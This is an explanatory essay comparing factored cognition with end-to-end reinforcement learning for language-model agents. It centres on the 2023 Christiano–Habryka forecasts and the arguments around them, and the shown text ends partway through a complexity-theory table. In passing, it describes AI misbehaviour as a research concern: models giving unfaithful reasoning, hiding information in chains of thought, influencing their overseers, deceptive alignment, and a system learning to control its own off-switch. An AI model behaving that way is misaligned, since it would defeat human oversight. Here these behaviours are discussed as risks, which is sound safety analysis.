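# Factored cognition versus end-to-end reinforcement learning as the path to capable language-model agents

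## The two predictions and what each says we should see

Factored cognition and end-to-end reinforcement learning are two ways of getting a language model to carry out long and difficult tasks. In factored cognition, a system splits the task into small subtasks, solves each one separately, and combines the answers through messages that a person can read. In end-to-end reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt whole tasks without telling it which steps to take, score the final results, and adjust the network to behave more as it did in the high-scoring attempts. A system can use both, so the dispute is about which will supply most of the ability and whether people will still be able to follow the work.

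Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about this in a public comment thread in 2023, and both made predictions. Christiano had helped develop the standard method for training language models on human ratings and had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about those risks.

### Models, chains of thought and agents

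A language model is a neural network that takes text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. One run of the network is a *forward pass*. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Each forward pass goes through a fixed stack of layers and leaves no intermediate result that a person can read. *Opaque serial depth* is the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through something readable. In a standard model, that is roughly one forward pass.

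For longer computations, a model has to write out intermediate steps. A model asked for 17 × 24 can output 408 immediately, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Later forward passes can then read the two products and only have to add them. Text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts is a *chain of thought* (CoT). What it can solve without one is its *no-CoT capability*.

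A chain of thought may look like the reasoning behind an answer without being that reasoning. The model might already have reached 408 and written the products because worked answers usually contain them. Stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* explains that faithfulness matters because people hope to check a model's process by reading its steps, which they can't do if the steps are unfaithful. *Internalised computation* is work that happens inside the network and leaves no readable result.

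A *language-model agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result and chooses again. The code and prompts around the model, called its *scaffold* or harness, determine what the model sees, when it runs and which tools it has. AutoGPT, a scaffold that drew wide attention in 2023, repeatedly prompted a model to set itself subgoals and work through them.

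### What training on final results means

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes large amounts of internet text and learns to predict the next word, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #18* describes. A second stage commonly uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's responses and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. If another AI system supplies the ratings, the method is called RLAIF.

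End-to-end reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a whole task. The agent works until it has something to hand in, perhaps after hundreds of tool calls, and the developers score that. Do the program's tests pass? Does the number match the known answer? Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the steps of one attempt, sₜ the text in front of the agent before step t, and R the score at the end. The simplest update changes the network's weights θ by

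Δθ ∝ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gave to the step it took. After a successful attempt every step in it becomes more likely in similar circumstances, the useless ones along with the useful ones. Over many attempts the useless ones average out, because they turn up about as often before failures (practical versions also subtract an average score from R, so that poor attempts push probabilities down). The formula has no term for whether a person could follow a step. Any training that rewards the final result only is *outcome-based*.

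The alternative is *process-based* training, in which an overseer judges each step on its merits and without waiting to see where it leads. The update then becomes

Δθ ∝ Σₜ rₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

with a separate judgement rₜ for each step. A clever step that the overseer can't make sense of earns little here, even if it would have led to the right answer. A bad step that the overseer likes earns a lot.

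### The exchange

Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, posted on 31 July 2023, discusses whether his centre's evaluation team should tell the public more about what language-model agents could do. The dispute grew out of a side claim in the post, where Christiano described such agents as built from model calls that solve tasks humans can understand and are joined by interfaces humans can understand, and said he thought progress in agents of this kind was good for safety.

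Habryka objected in the comments that the description did not fit existing systems. He wrote that splitting tasks into comprehensible pieces improved performance on almost nothing and that AutoGPT did not work. He also doubted that the description would fit later systems better. RLHF already rewarded short responses, which pushed models to plan internally, and he thought developers would probably train agents in complicated game-like environments to teach them long-term planning. He expected the results to still be language-model agents, but not decomposed ones, and suggested a bet.

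Christiano conceded that the more complex agents of the day added only a little value, but he thought the trend would make them important pretty soon. He was willing to bet on increasingly wide gaps between a model's snap judgements, its performance with chain of thought and its performance with tools. He had no strong view on more complex decompositions, unless context length (how much text a model can take in at once) turned out to be a serious limit. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy (probably smaller than RLHF)".

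In his second comment, Habryka distinguished prompting a model to think more productively from factored cognition proper, which means starting a separate process that solves a subproblem and passes its answer back up. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. He knew of no task, short of very contrived ones, where factored cognition beat good prompting, though he accepted another commenter's suggestion of Voyager, a scaffolded agent that plays Minecraft, as a good example. He also did not recognise imitation of human steps in what models did well. They recalled facts across a far wider range than any person, and Codex, OpenAI's programming model, mostly solved a problem in one go, faster than he could type. He predicted that chain of thought would become less faithful as models became more capable, and that other ways of doing the same job inside the model would take over. He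 also expected more end-to-end optimisation and thought it would make a big difference, though he was "not super confident" of this. In the exchange about Voyager, he added that if OpenAI wanted to build a good agent, it would probably do a lot of reinforcement learning and put a fairly simple scaffold around the result, which would not matter much to performance. He had no strong opinion about tools in general and supposed that models would call programming interfaces much as people do. With more end-to-end training, he expected the code they write for subproblems to become less readable, but said he would not yet bet on it.

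Christiano answered with the three forecasts that people now usually take from *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*:

1. The gap between giving an answer straight off and using chain of thought, tools and decomposition will continue to grow. This holds even though chain of thought will become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, since models will increasingly be able to answer those in a single shot.
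2. There is a 50% chance that context-hiding decomposition, in which whoever solves a subtask sees only that subtask, obviously improves performance by an amount comparable to chain of thought.
3. Models that developers train end to end on task performance will still use "superficially human-comprehensible reasoning steps", break tasks into comprehensible pieces and use human interfaces for tools.

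He added that the disagreement was starting to feel a bit semantic, and in places it was. Both men expected unfaithful reasoning on questions that have become easy for a model, and expected models to use tools through the interfaces that people use. Because of the word "superficially", a model whose tidy written steps had nothing to do with its answers would support both Christiano's third forecast and Habryka's forecast about faithfulness.

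Elsewhere in the thread, Christiano described an approach that combines decomposition with reinforcement learning. A commenter had asked whether it would be safer to rely on chain of thought and decomposition and leave reinforcement learning out. Christiano guessed that such systems would not be competitive enough. To him, the obvious approach was to use chain of thought and decomposition to get better answers than the model gives alone, then train the model to give those answers directly, which is known as *amplification and distillation*. For the distillation, he preferred process-based reinforcement learning to plain imitation of the good answers. He saw a good chance that even this would fall short, in which case developers would need new techniques or would have to use outcomes carefully in training. Distillation deliberately moves work from readable steps into the network. His own plan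 would therefore raise no-CoT capability, so such a rise is not by itself evidence for Habryka's view.

The thread resumed some time after June 2024. A new commenter called the forecast of internalised reasoning largely falsified for as long as transformers, the standard architecture, remain dominant, because they are poor at chaining facts together inside the network. In reply, a defender of the forecast argued that models need visible reasoning only for the problems that are hardest for them and easily internalise the rest. This is a much weaker claim than that internal computation will take over, and Christiano could accept it almost unchanged.

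### Five questions inside the dispute

At least five properties of these agents can vary separately. Much of the misunderstanding between the two sides comes from treating "decomposed" and "legible" as one property, and "trained end to end" and "opaque" as its opposite.

An engineer can write the decomposition into the scaffold, or the model can choose it, using habits shaped by training. Christiano's original description leaned towards interfaces that people design, but his third forecast is about models that, after end-to-end training, decide for themselves how to split up tasks.

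*Do subtasks hide context?* A model that writes a plan and works through it in one long text has decomposed the task without hiding any context, since it can look back at the whole problem at every step. In context-hiding decomposition, the solver sees only the subtask. This works only if someone can state each subtask so that it makes sense alone, which is a much stronger requirement on the task. Christiano's 50% applies only to context-hiding decomposition.

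*Can a person read the steps?* In this debate, a step is *legible* if a person can tell what it does by reading it. A step written in grammatical English may still not be legible. For example, someone who reads "apply the usual correction" may not know which correction is meant.

Reasoning steps are faithful if the model's answer depends on them, and legible if people can read them. A model may write clear steps that have no effect on its answer, or it may rely entirely on steps written in a private shorthand and fail when they are deleted. Researchers usually test faithfulness by cutting the chain short or changing a figure in it, then checking whether the answer changes.

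Whether training rewards steps or results doesn't depend on the agent's structure. A team can train an engineer-designed pipeline on final results alone, in which case the messages between its parts may gradually stop meaning what the engineer intended. A team can also have an overseer rate every step of a single agent with no prescribed structure. Habryka's worry is about rewarding results, whatever the structure.

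### One research task in four designs

Suppose a ministry wants to know how far sales of sugary drinks would fall under a national tax of 20%. It needs to find out from published studies how much of the tax shops pass on to customers and how strongly sales respond to price. If shops pass on 80% of the tax, prices rise by 16%, and if each 1% rise in price cuts sales by 1.25%, sales fall by 20%. But the study with the largest fall comes from a city whose residents can drive across the boundary to buy untaxed drinks, so its figure overstates what a national tax would do.

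A fixed pipeline is the classic form of factored cognition. An engineer writes a program in which one call to the model produces search queries. For each paper found, a fresh call receives only that paper and fills in a form with the two quantities. A final call receives only the forms and writes the estimate. The call that reads the city study isn't given the context that the question is about a national tax, so the inflated figure goes into the average unless the engineer included a line about cross-border shopping on the form. An official who doubts the estimate can check the forms one by one. The estimate is probably based on them, since the final call receives nothing else, but the model may instead reproduce a typical figure from pretraining.

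In the end-to-end approach, developers train a single agent on thousands of research questions with known answers and reward it for correct answers. The agent gets the ministry's question, a search tool and a code interpreter, and keeps everything it finds in one long context. When it reaches the city study, it can notice the problem because the question is still in that context. Its notes will probably read like a research assistant's, but we can be less sure than with the forms that they produced the answer. The agent may have settled on 20% after the first paper and written the rest to justify it, and a reward for correct answers would not penalise that if 20% was right.

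A trained *orchestrator* is a model that assigns subtasks to *subagents*, other model instances that carry them out and report back. Developers again reward the quality of the final estimate, but the orchestrator has to write each assignment, and each subagent sees only what it receives. Over many tasks, the orchestrator can learn that assignments work better when they include a sentence such as "we are interested in a national tax, so note any cross-border shopping". Context is hidden from the subagents, as it is in the pipeline, but no engineer chose how to split the task. The reports must carry information from the papers, because the orchestrator doesn't see the papers itself. But training on results puts no direct pressure on how the reports are worded. If terse codes work as well as sentences for the two models, the reward doesn't favor sentences.

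A model with no visible steps reads the question and outputs "about 20%". It may have combined the two quantities internally or recalled a sentence from some report, and the official can't tell which. It could have been trained by pretraining alone, by rewarding results, or by distillation from any of the other designs. Such a model usually computes its answer in the forward passes that produce it. Some newer architectures send the model's internal state through the same layers several times before it writes a token (*recurrent depth*), which lets it do more computation that isn't visible.

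| | Who chooses the split | Do subtasks hide context? | Can a person read the steps? | Do readable steps do the work? | What does training reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The engineer | Yes | Yes | Largely, by construction | Nothing specific to the task, in the plain version |
| Single trained agent | The model, after training | No | Usually, to begin with | Open; needs a test | Results |
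| Trained orchestrator with subagents | The model, after training | Yes | Usually, to begin with | The reports carry something; how much of it a reader sees is open | Results |
| Immediate answer | Nobody outside the network | No | There are none | Does not arise | Varies |

If orchestrators turned out to be the best systems available, that would not settle which prediction was better. Christiano would be right that context-hiding decomposition helps, and Habryka would be right that end-to-end training makes the difference.

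### What would count for or against each prediction

Neither man fixed a date or a benchmark, so some of the terms need pinning down before evidence can bear on them.

Whether the gap between answering at once and answering with chain of thought grows depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose an older model gets 20% of a test right when it answers at once and 60% with chain of thought, and a newer model gets 85% and 95%. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 10. On a harder test, far beyond the older model, the newer one might get 5% at once and 50% with chain of thought, a gap of 45. Christiano's parenthesis about fixed difficulty shows that he meant tasks at the edge of what each model can do, so a fair test has to use tasks that are hard for the model being tested. Tests of faithfulness also need hard tasks, because both predictions include a drop in faithfulness on easy ones.

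The gain from context-hiding decomposition is to be compared with the gain from chain of thought, which is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy without it. On a natural reading, the gain from decomposition is the accuracy of the decomposed system minus the accuracy of the same model when it reasons in one context with the whole problem in view. Both systems should use about the same amount of computation, since otherwise the decomposed one may score higher just by running the model more often. A forecast of 50% can't do very well or very badly, because it earns 0.25 under the usual squared-error score whatever happens. Habryka gave no probability of his own, though his remarks on factored cognition suggest one below 50%.

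Measuring the effect of end-to-end training requires comparing the same base model in the same scaffold, with and without the training. If reinforcement learning on results teaches a model to use its chain of thought better, the gap widens as Christiano predicted, but because of training that he expected to matter little.

| Prediction | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
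| Christiano: the gap between immediate answers and answers with chain of thought, tools and decomposition keeps growing | On tasks at each generation's frontier, newer models gain more from written reasoning and tools than older ones did | Immediate answers catch up on frontier tasks |
| Christiano, at 50%: context-hiding decomposition obviously helps about as much as chain of thought | With equal computation, splitting a task among solvers who see only their own piece beats one full-context run by a margin like that of chain of thought over immediate answers | The gain is small, or vanishes once the single run gets equal computation |
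| Christiano: end-to-end training makes at most a marginal difference | The same base model in the same scaffold does about as well without training on final results | Training on final results adds more than RLHF did |
| Christiano: models trained end to end keep superficially comprehensible steps, comprehensible pieces and human tool interfaces | After heavy training on results, people can still read the reasoning and the tool calls | The text drifts into shorthand or code that people can't follow |
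| Habryka: end-to-end training makes a big difference and elaborate scaffolds matter little | A trained agent in a simple scaffold beats a less trained model in an elaborate one | Elaborate scaffolds keep a large advantage even around trained agents |
| Habryka: chain of thought becomes less faithful as capability rises | On tasks equally hard for each model, changing or deleting written steps alters the answers of stronger models less | Stronger models depend on their written steps as much as weaker ones, or more |
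| Habryka: computation inside the model takes over the work of chain of thought | Models solve frontier tasks with few or no readable steps | Frontier tasks continue to require long written reasoning |
| Habryka, tentatively: code that models write for subproblems becomes less readable | Reviewers find the code harder to follow as training on whole tasks increases | Readability holds steady or improves |

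## Arguments made in advance for each path

Both sides' predictions rest on arguments made before any language-model agent was good enough to test. Some concern cost, others how companies divide work, and others how much a network can compute before it has to output text. Christiano's argument started from a problem about supervision.

### Building a stronger system out of a weaker one

People can train a model by showing it how to do a task or by rating its attempts. Neither works if the task is so hard that nobody can do it or recognise a good attempt. For such tasks, Christiano proposed letting a human supervisor consult copies of the model. He traces this idea in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* to posts he wrote in 2015 and 2016.

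Suppose Ana has a model that answers questions about as well as she could in ten minutes, and someone asks her a question that would take her a week. She splits it into parts, sends each part to a copy of the model and puts the answers together. Developers distil the combined answers into a new model, and Ana gets copies of that one and takes on harder questions. If Mₖ is the model after k rounds and A(M) is a person assisted by copies of M, each round computes

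Mₖ₊₁ = Distill(A(Mₖ))

In the imagined limit, a person consults copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". The argument for the scheme runs as follows:

1. A person with many copies of a trustworthy model can answer harder questions than the model can alone.
2. Training can put most of that improvement into a new model.
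3. If the old model was trustworthy and a person supervised the combining, the new model is trustworthy too.
4. Therefore, repeating the cycle can take a trusted model from below human ability to above it.

The premises have to hold in every round. If training loses more than splitting the task gained, progress stops. Keeping the model trustworthy is even harder, because small failures accumulate. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving trustworthiness, the model would have only about a 37% chance of remaining trustworthy after a hundred rounds, unless people caught and repaired failures along the way.

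Christiano preferred process-based reinforcement learning to imitation for the distillation because he expected imitation to impair performance significantly. Imitation penalises any departure from the example, even where another wording would be just as good, while an overseer can approve either. He thought the two methods carried about the same risk and guessed that the process-based one would reduce the chance of a hopelessly uncompetitive system by perhaps 30%. If imitation had a 60% chance of failing in this way, process-based training would still have a 42% chance, so his estimate is not a strong case that the plan would compete.

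A commenter in the thread disputed the claim about risk, arguing that a model rewarded for satisfying an overseer can learn to influence the overseer, because their conversation is an environment in which the model's outputs have consequences. The commenter preferred making imitation-trained models larger to changing what training rewards. Christiano's main concern about larger models was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. He said he would quickly change his mind if process-based training turned out to make this more likely at a given level of capability.

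Ought, a non-profit research lab, built a research programme around factored cognition, the hypothesis that people or models could do demanding intellectual work in small pieces, with each worker knowing little about the whole. It tested this on groups of people. In 2022 Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun also argued for supervising process rather than outcomes. For many important questions, no one can score the outcome in time. A government that wants a thirty-year forecast can't wait thirty years to reward the model, but an expert can judge today whether each inference in the forecast is sound. They also argued that rewarding outcomes, where they are available, teaches a model to get the result by whatever means work, including means nobody would approve.

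Ought's argument from missing outcomes holds where outcomes are unavailable, but it gives developers little reason to avoid outcome-based training in fields where results are easy to check. Tests can check a program, and many mathematical answers can be verified quickly. Programming is also worth a great deal of money. If training in these fields improves a model's general reasoning, it may also improve the forecasts that no one can score.

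### Why a model might keep reasoning in words

Amplification is a plan that developers would have to adopt. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2023 whether readable reasoning might win without anyone planning it. His *Translucent Thoughts* hypotheses concern the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs), by which he meant the first systems able to automate all cognitive tasks:

1. The first AGIs will have language models at their core.
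2. A language model can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
3. Language models will solve complex tasks by writing English text, for instance in chains of thought or in messages to other models.

Roger's main argument concerns serial steps, which are computations that each need the result of the one before. A forward pass can do only about as many of these as the network has layers, and Roger expected models with many more than 2,000 layers to be too expensive to train before 2030. A person needs minutes to work out a complex deception, which comes to more than 100,000 serial steps at about a millisecond per neuron firing. A model can take more steps by writing out intermediate results. Roger assumed that perhaps one token in ten carries a useful result, so a 100-layer model that writes 4,000 tokens would have about 400 × 100 = 40,000 useful steps, compared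 with 100 if it answered immediately.

A model needs some way to carry results forward. The argument for using English is that pretraining has already taught the model to read, write and reason in the language of its training text. A private code, or a direct channel for its internal states, would require new mechanisms, and reinforcement learning would give little reward for partly developed ones. Roger also thought that choosing one word at a time helps reasoning because it discards noise and commits the model to one line of thought.

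He put the probability that all three hypotheses are true at about 20%, on condition that AGI arrives before 2030. The condition matters because more time would allow more computation for reinforcement learning and more new architectures, both of which weaken the case for English. If the hypotheses were independent and equally probable, each would have a probability of about 58%, so someone who accepts the 20% figure could still consider each one more likely than not. The hypothesis about plans to defeat humanity matters for safety but not for the dispute about ability, since someone could reject it and still expect agents to do their hardest work in text.

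Roger wrote that the most important way he could be wrong was that reinforcement learning might prove much stronger than he expected once developers used enough computation. Models could then develop a more powerful language than English or stop needing text at all. He also defined English broadly, including text that training had packed with information people can't see, as long as the text was not completely opaque. His hypotheses could therefore come true even if overseers could read only part of the information in the text.

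Another argument for decomposition compares prices. A commenter in Christiano's thread pointed out that training is expensive and running a model is cheap, so someone will often get a scaffold to do a task passably before anyone trains a model to do it well. Suppose the extra training costs T, one ordinary run costs c, and a scaffold needs k runs to match the trained model. For n tasks, the scaffold is cheaper as long as

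n(k − 1)c < T

If training costs $10 million, a run costs $1 and a scaffold needs 20 runs per task, the scaffold is cheaper up to about 526,000 tasks. The scaffold is therefore the better choice for a ministry with one question about sugary drinks, while the developer of a coding assistant that handles millions of requests should pay for the training. The inequality implies that scaffolds will come first and that training will replace them on the most common tasks, which is roughly the sequence that amplification and distillation follows by design.

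Habryka wondered whether even the early advantage of scaffolds came from unequal access. People outside the large developers can write scaffolds but can't train frontier models, so they would build scaffolds whichever method was better. Christiano argued that if companies spend billions on larger models and only millions on agents, they have probably missed cheap ways to improve agents. Even if that was true in 2023, it may be little evidence of which method will work better once both are well funded.

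### General methods against human design

The best-known argument for end-to-end training is based on the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, claims that general methods that make use of computation have beaten every alternative by a large margin over 70 years of research. He reasons that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and that only general methods, chiefly search and learning, turn more computation into more ability. He argues that researchers who build in their own knowledge of chess or speech get ahead for a while, but the general method overtakes them over a slightly longer period than a typical research project.

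Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods by which a system can find that complexity for itself. His warning applies to a pipeline that an engineer designs for research questions, because the engineer has to foresee every complication, such as the cross-border shopping in the drinks-tax example. An agent that learns from thousands of questions can instead pick up what matters in each.

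Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" counts against decompositions that engineers design, but not against decomposition in general. Running forty copies of a model on forty parts of a problem is also a way to use computation, and search is one of the two general methods Sutton recommends. A model that learns when to delegate, and what instructions to give the copy that does the work, would support both the bitter lesson and decomposition. The lesson also has no direct bearing on whether people will be able to read the result, since what a system learns from human text may look a lot like human text.

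In 2023 Christiano conceded part of the bitter lesson. He expected it to "apply strongly" to systems optimised end to end, and wrote that understanding how to assemble agents from readable parts would have at best marginal relevance to them. In the same exchange he guessed that end-to-end optimisation would add little. If it turned out to add a lot, he had already agreed that carefully designed interfaces would not be what made those systems good.

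Gwern Branwen made a related argument about what people will want from AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to proposals to keep AI safe by building only tools. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had explained that a tool works out which action would score best and shows its reasoning to a person, while an agent works out the same action and carries it out. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they will cost less and be more intelligent.

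The argument from speed uses Amdahl's law, by which the time taken by the rest of a process limits the gain from speeding up one part. If a person's checking takes a fraction h of the total time, no improvement elsewhere can make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. For example, if an official spends one hour checking work that takes five hours in all, even an instantaneous agent makes the work only five times as fast. As agents improve, the check takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and the temptation to remove it grows. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow this down, but expects the pressure to remain.

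The argument from intelligence is that choosing which part of an input to examine, how long to compute and which data to request are all actions, so a system that learns to choose them well will also predict and classify better. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games, then surpassed all human players by playing against itself.

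He adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always refrain from acting, so anything a tool can do, an agent can do too. If Π is the set of available strategies and V measures performance, then

max V over Π(agent) ≥ max V over Π(tool)

because the agent's set contains the tool's. The inequality is true, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and says nothing about what training will find. A larger set of strategies can be harder to search. Gwern says as much in his caveats, which require enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help and a horizon long enough to repay its exploration. One could prove in the same way that a model free to write anything will do at least as well as a model that must write readable English. That wouldn't tell us whether training finds the better, unreadable method, and Roger's argument is precisely that it would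 have trouble doing so.

A tool also differs from a decomposed system, because an agent can act without approval and still work in steps that people can read afterwards. Gwern's argument from cost is a serious objection to a scheme in which someone inspects each step before the next begins, but a much weaker one to Christiano's forecast about superficially readable agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a rival approach called comprehensive AI services. In his 2019 report, developers build systems for bounded tasks such as translating, designing or testing. Because these services can also help develop new ones, the collection can grow until it covers everything people would want from a general agent, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists Drexler's report as the opposing view,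 that narrow tools win economically despite the advantages of agency.

The weak point is coordination, because someone or something has to decide which services to call, in what order, and what to do when their outputs conflict. If people decide, their speed limits the whole system, by Amdahl's law. If a system decides, that system looks much like an agent, even if everything below it is a service. Drexler didn't deny that agents would exist. A comment titled *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes the importance of concerns about agents rather than disputing it. The commenter thinks tools are probably key components of systems that people can debug, but also that anyone who can build a well-behaved general system from them could easily use the same methods to build a badly behaved agent.

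Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, took a position between the two. He accepted that people would build agents and find them useful, but argued that systems would specialise. Large models trained to predict static data would supply most of the intelligence, because such training turns computation into ability very efficiently, and agents would use that intelligence. This fits Christiano's guess that end-to-end optimisation adds only a little. Barak's argument would fail if reinforcement learning came to supply much of the ability.

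### Whether hard problems come apart

All the arguments for decomposition assume that hard problems divide into parts that make sense on their own. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, attacked this assumption in a 2022 post that he labelled an uncharitable rant, meant to convey his intuitions more than his considered view. His target was decomposition as a way to make AI safe, and he compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. His argument was roughly this:

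1. If decomposition is to be the main route to safe AI, people must be able to split nearly every hard problem, and then its subproblems, all the way down.
2. People are bad at finding new ways to split problems, as anyone who has worked in a company can see.
3. HCH consists of imitations of people, so it will be bad at this too.
4. Therefore, it will fail on problems that matter, since one part that nobody can split is enough to ruin the whole.

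Wentworth used ordinary cases to support the claim about people. A business owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law usually write a worse contract together than an owner who knows the law herself. A product designer who can also program does better than a designer and a programmer who have to explain things to each other. For centuries, firms have had strong reasons to solve this problem, and they still have no general solution. Wentworth called interfaces a scarce resource, meaning that clean places to divide a problem are rare and valuable. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics.

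Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to these debates, questioned the comparison with companies. Economists attribute most of the waste in organisations to members wanting different things. HCH has an unlimited supply of copies of one person, who all want the same thing, so Dai asked why it should have the same problems as a firm. Wentworth replied that much of the difficulty is about information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and weren't trying to claim credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where everyone trusted everyone else to be honest. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules until they put a price on each unit of infection risk. The price helped because no one could easily tell how much an outing was worth to somebody else.

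Wentworth also saw a danger in the size of the tree. A copy near the bottom ignores its assignment and sends up a message that it says the person at the top urgently needs to hear. If the message is gripping, the next copy passes it on whether or not it's true. A large enough tree produces many such messages, and even if every copy means well, the ones that reach the top are selected for how gripping they are rather than for accuracy.

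Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that teams of AI systems differ from bureaucracies in useful ways. A company has to train each employee separately, but a developer who trains one model to delegate and report well can run any number of copies. Wentworth accepted this point and said that it should play a larger part in such proposals. Shah also noted that the process grows exponentially. If each system can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth was not persuaded, because bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow and he saw no reason to expect the trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

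Shah's point about protocols matters most for trained orchestrators, because reinforcement learning can improve how a model writes assignments over millions of attempts, far more practice than any firm gets. Wentworth's standard is also far stricter than Christiano's forecast, because a safety plan fails if even one essential subproblem can't be split. Christiano gave a 50% chance that context-hiding decomposition would clearly improve performance, which it could do even if half of all problems can't be split this way.

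Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, gave a more specific reason why design work is hard to split up. In his old job he helped invent devices, which involved sketching algorithms, reading laser specifications and working out what users needed, though he wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was a different algorithm, and only someone who understood both would see it. He argued that ten people could design a device together if they constantly explained things to each other, but that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

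Byrnes argued that a solver that knows only its subtask will miss solutions that lie elsewhere in the project. But he doubted that letting the solver know the whole system's goal and act to advance it would still count as decomposition or make anything safer. The risk of missed solutions is a good argument against hiding context, though his doubt about safety is less convincing, because a solver can know the whole project and still report in steps that people can read. Briefing a copy of a model is also much easier than briefing a colleague, since a program can paste in the entire project file.

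Another of Byrnes's arguments favours reinforcement learning directly. He compared inventing a concept to playing a difficult game, in which there are many possible moves, each opens up others, and the player often learns only in hindsight which were wise. He concluded that an AI that invents concepts must try lines of thought and learn from how they turn out. He also thought this dangerous, because a system that learns to set itself subgoals and plan ahead might also learn that nobody can switch it off if it controls the switch. It is less clear whether the learning has to come from final results. An experienced overseer can sometimes tell that an idea is promising before it produces results, and process-based training depends on how often that happens.

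### Why safety researchers care, and why that settles little

Christiano gave several reasons to prefer agents built from readable parts. Such an agent takes steps that a person would rate highly, so it doesn't need a measurable goal that it could satisfy in an unintended way. A good scaffold also lets a weaker model reach a given level of ability, and he thought weaker models were less prone to deceptive alignment. People can also see more of what the system is doing and have more places to intervene.

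*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o3 model, argues that using reinforcement learning to reward solutions to open-ended problems would encourage models to exceed human ability and plan far ahead. Training a model only to predict human text does little to encourage either. The rewards would also favour any chain of thought that leads to a good result, including one that looks logical but carries hidden information.

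These arguments concern what would happen if developers took one path or the other. They give no reason to think that developers will take the safer one, and it is easy to mistake "this would be better" for "this will happen" when the same people defend both. Suppose a readable agent costs 30% more to run. Its developer pays the whole 30%, while everyone benefits from the lower risk, including competitors who paid nothing. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. The essay on reinforcement learning admits in a footnote that its author had perhaps been too optimistic about how much effort would go into better systems built around unchanged models.

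Safety and commercial interests sometimes favor the same design. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares systems by where control is located, from services that leave decisions to people to agents that learn to make decisions themselves. When control is in ordinary software outside the model, developers can log what an agent does, restrict its tools and fix faults without retraining it, all of which is useful to a business. But performance then depends on details such as prompt format, and training on results can remove some of this fragility. According to the paper, end-to-end learning is likely to displace hand-built orchestration unless someone deliberately resists it, even though this would weaken outside oversight.

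Roger and Christiano responded to this by looking for ways to change the incentives. Roger suggested moving money and talent into networks of language models, so that his hypotheses would be more likely to come true. Christiano thought that building no powerful AI for a long time would be safest, but that it would take strong global coordination. He saw technical safety work as a way to reduce how much governments and companies would have to give up to be cautious.

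## What formal results show about steps, depth and reward

Fabien Roger expected hard reasoning to stay in text because one forward pass can do only about as many serial steps as the network has layers. Complexity theorists have made that limit precise. Others have studied whether labelled intermediate steps make learning easier, and whether it matters that rewards come only at the end. All of this work concerns idealised systems, and some of the theorems seem to imply much less about agents of ordinary size.

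### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Suppose we have five cups in a row and a list of n shuffles, such as "swap the first cup with the third", and we want to know whether the shuffles return the cups to their original order. A person would go down the list and keep track of the current arrangement. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps has the same number of layers however long the list is.

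Within a layer, a transformer mostly adds, multiplies and compares numbers for all tokens at once. A circuit can do the same work with a fixed number of layers of simple gates: AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. The cup problem is probably outside it. If it were inside, TC⁰ would also contain every problem in the class NC¹, which most theorists think is larger, though nobody has proved it.

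Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps add. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that a transformer can solve if it writes t(n) tokens before it answers, and TIME(t(n)) the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) operations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved

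TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

A transformer can compute with t(n) written tokens whatever a Turing machine can compute in t(n) steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly quadratic time, because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones.

| Tokens written before answering, for an input of length n | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
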